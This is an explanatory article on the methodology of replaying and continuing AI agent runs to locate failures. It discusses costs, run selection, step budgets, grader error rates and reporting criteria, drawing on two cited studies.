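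Restarting a run from the middle saves less than half of the reading, because the later steps have the longest histories. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the history and the model reads the whole history before every action. In a complete run of 60 steps, the model reads about 915,000 tokens. In a continuation from step 30, it reads about 683,000, or 75 percent as many. Servers can store and reuse their calculations for text they have already processed, which reduces the computation when many continuations share a beginning.

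Asking a model to read the log is far cheaper than running experiments. Shen and colleagues spent 53 dollars on all the judges' labels for their main agent, including repeats, while measuring the runs took 15,576 continuations. The difference in cost probably explains why so many studies still rely on labels.

### What is left after selection

Because continuations are expensive, researchers use them on runs they expect to learn from. Shen and colleagues kept only 47 of their 380 failed runs, mainly because few tasks had a sufficient mix of successes and failures. Those 47 runs come from 18 tasks, with up to three from each, so they provide less independent evidence than 47 runs from separate tasks would.

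The mixed results were partly luck. An agent with a true success rate of 10 percent on a task will reach the required minimum of two successes in 19 percent of sets of eight attempts. Its failed runs then look like promising attempts that went wrong, even though their chance of success was low from the start. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing tasks from one set of attempts and estimating the starting success rate from another.

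Canale and Soulis selected almost the opposite kind of failure, one that the agent would repeat, so that a success after a correction would be evidence that the correction worked. They replayed each candidate run five times from its first irreversible step, keeping the agent's own action at that step. They kept a failed run if at most one continuation succeeded and a successful run if at least four did. Of the 143 candidates, they kept 103, including 62 failed runs.

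The two studies therefore describe different kinds of failure. The failures in the 47 coding runs are mostly lapses on tasks the agent can solve, while those in the 62 back-office runs are mostly habitual mistakes. A finding that agents go wrong early in the coding runs need not hold for the back-office runs, where the chance of success may have been low before the agent did anything. Neither sample shows how common its kind of failure is.

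A filter can also be less strict than it looks, because a run that is stable at one step may not be stable at another. The 62 failed runs had an average success rate of 3.5 percent when restarted at the first irreversible step, but 27.7 percent when restarted at random steps. Some of those random steps come earlier, when the agent still has more ways to avoid the mistake. Some runs also passed the filter because their five continuations happened to go badly.

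### Why stronger agents are harder to study

Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92 percent of its tasks at the first attempt. They got three repeated failures (at least two failures in three tries) from 210 first attempts. The filter removed all three because the agent recovered in 60 to 80 percent of continuations. The same procedure had produced 21 usable failures from a weaker agent on 20 of the same tasks.

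Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If an agent fails each attempt at a task with probability f, an attempt leads to a repeated failure with probability

f × [1 − (1 − f)²].

When the failure rate f falls from 0.4 to 0.08, a factor of 5, the number of repeated failures falls from 26 to 1.2 per 100 first attempts, a factor of 21. In 210 attempts, an agent with a uniform 8 percent failure rate would produce 2.6 repeated failures by chance, so the three that the researchers found may not have had a lasting cause.

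Harder tasks would produce more failures, but their runs tend to be longer and cost more to replay. Shen and colleagues faced the same difficulty, as their selection left 21 usable tasks for the stronger agent and 44 for the weaker one. Much of the detailed evidence about causes therefore comes from small models, and 41 of the 62 back-office failures come from one small model.

Tasks that an agent never solves need a different experiment, because no step can lower a success rate that is already zero. Researchers can instead test whether a correction raises the rate. Even a few successes are informative, since the agent had none without the correction.

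### Running out of steps

A continuation from step 70 of a run with a 100-step limit has only 30 steps left. Suppose the refund agent has the right plan after step 85 and needs all 15 remaining steps to carry it out. At step 86 it rereads an order. This does no harm except to use up a step, but the plan no longer fits in the 14 steps left. The chance of success falls sharply at that step, so the reread looks like a late cause of the failure.

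In the coding runs, 31 percent of continuations overall used up their remaining steps, and all of those failed. The share was 6 percent for runs where the agent had originally submitted an answer and 62 percent for runs that had originally hit the step limit. For the weaker agent, the overall share was 58 percent.

To measure the effect, Shen and colleagues repeated the coarse search on ten runs and gave every continuation the full 100 steps. The decisive step moved later in four of them, by 15 to 54 steps. In two of those four it moved to the last step, so the agent could still have succeeded almost until the end if it had had more time. For the weaker agent, the decisive step moved later in all ten runs.

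Continuing a run with only the remaining budget shows whether it could still have succeeded under its own rules, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to restart it. Continuing with the full budget shows whether the agent could still have solved the task, which is closer to testing whether it had made a mistake. A large difference between the two results suggests that the agent was too slow rather than wrong.

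Canale and Soulis set aside 31 first attempts that hit the step limit. In 26 of these, the agent had already completed the task but had not declared it finished. Researchers who counted these 26 as failures would have looked for mistakes that the agents never made.

### Errors in grading

Automatic tests can be unreliable, so Shen and colleagues regraded a random tenth of the distinct code changes. None of the 46 verdicts changed, which is consistent with a true rate of change of up to about 6 percent. Regrading only detects inconsistent tests, so it would miss a test that accepts the same wrong repair every time, as the checker in the Chicago snow task accepted a lucky guess.

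Canale and Soulis tested their grader on all 720 task instances they generated. A program that knew the correct result passed every instance, and an agent that did nothing failed every one. The grader could still reject an unusual but valid solution.

Even a small grader error rate can hide the point at which a run can no longer succeed. Shen and colleagues place this point of no return where 24 continuations produce no success. If the grader wrongly passes 5 percent of failures, it will pass at least one of the 24 continuations from a state with no chance of success in 1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71 percent of tests, and the point of no return will appear too late or not at all.

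Discarding continuations can similarly distort a success rate. Shen and colleagues excluded 178 continuations in which the system had stopped a program, usually for using too much memory, and replaced them with new ones. Most came from one task, where a natural but wrong repair creates an endless loop. Those were real failures of the agent. If 35 of 100 continuations succeed, 30 get stuck in a loop and 35 fail in other ways, the success rate is 35 percent, but discarding the loops raises it to 50 percent.

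### What a study should report

Shen and colleagues list criteria that their method had to meet before they would draw conclusions. Two of the criteria were that at least 70 percent of the selected runs replayed and that fewer than 35 percent of continuations ran out of steps. Their main agent met both, at 73 percent and 31 percent respectively. The weaker agent failed the second, so they used its runs mainly to confirm the results about judges' labels. Such thresholds are most useful when researchers set them before seeing the data.

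A reader who wants to judge an experiment on long runs needs the following:

- **Replay:** how many runs the researchers could rebuild, how closely the rebuilt state had to match, and what they did with the rest.
- **Model:** the exact version, settings and dates of use, and whether the changed and unchanged continuations ran over the same period.
- **Selection:** the number of runs and distinct tasks left after each stage, starting from all attempts.
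- **Samples:** the number of continuations at each step, with margins of error, for both the correction and the placebo.
- **Search:** how many steps and corrections the researchers tried, and whether new continuations confirmed the ones they report.
- **Budget:** how many steps each continuation had left, how many continuations ran out, and whether a full budget changes the result.
- **Grading:** how often the grader errs in each direction, and how many continuations the researchers discarded and why.
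- **Cost:** the total number of continuations and tokens, so that others can tell whether they could afford to repeat the study.
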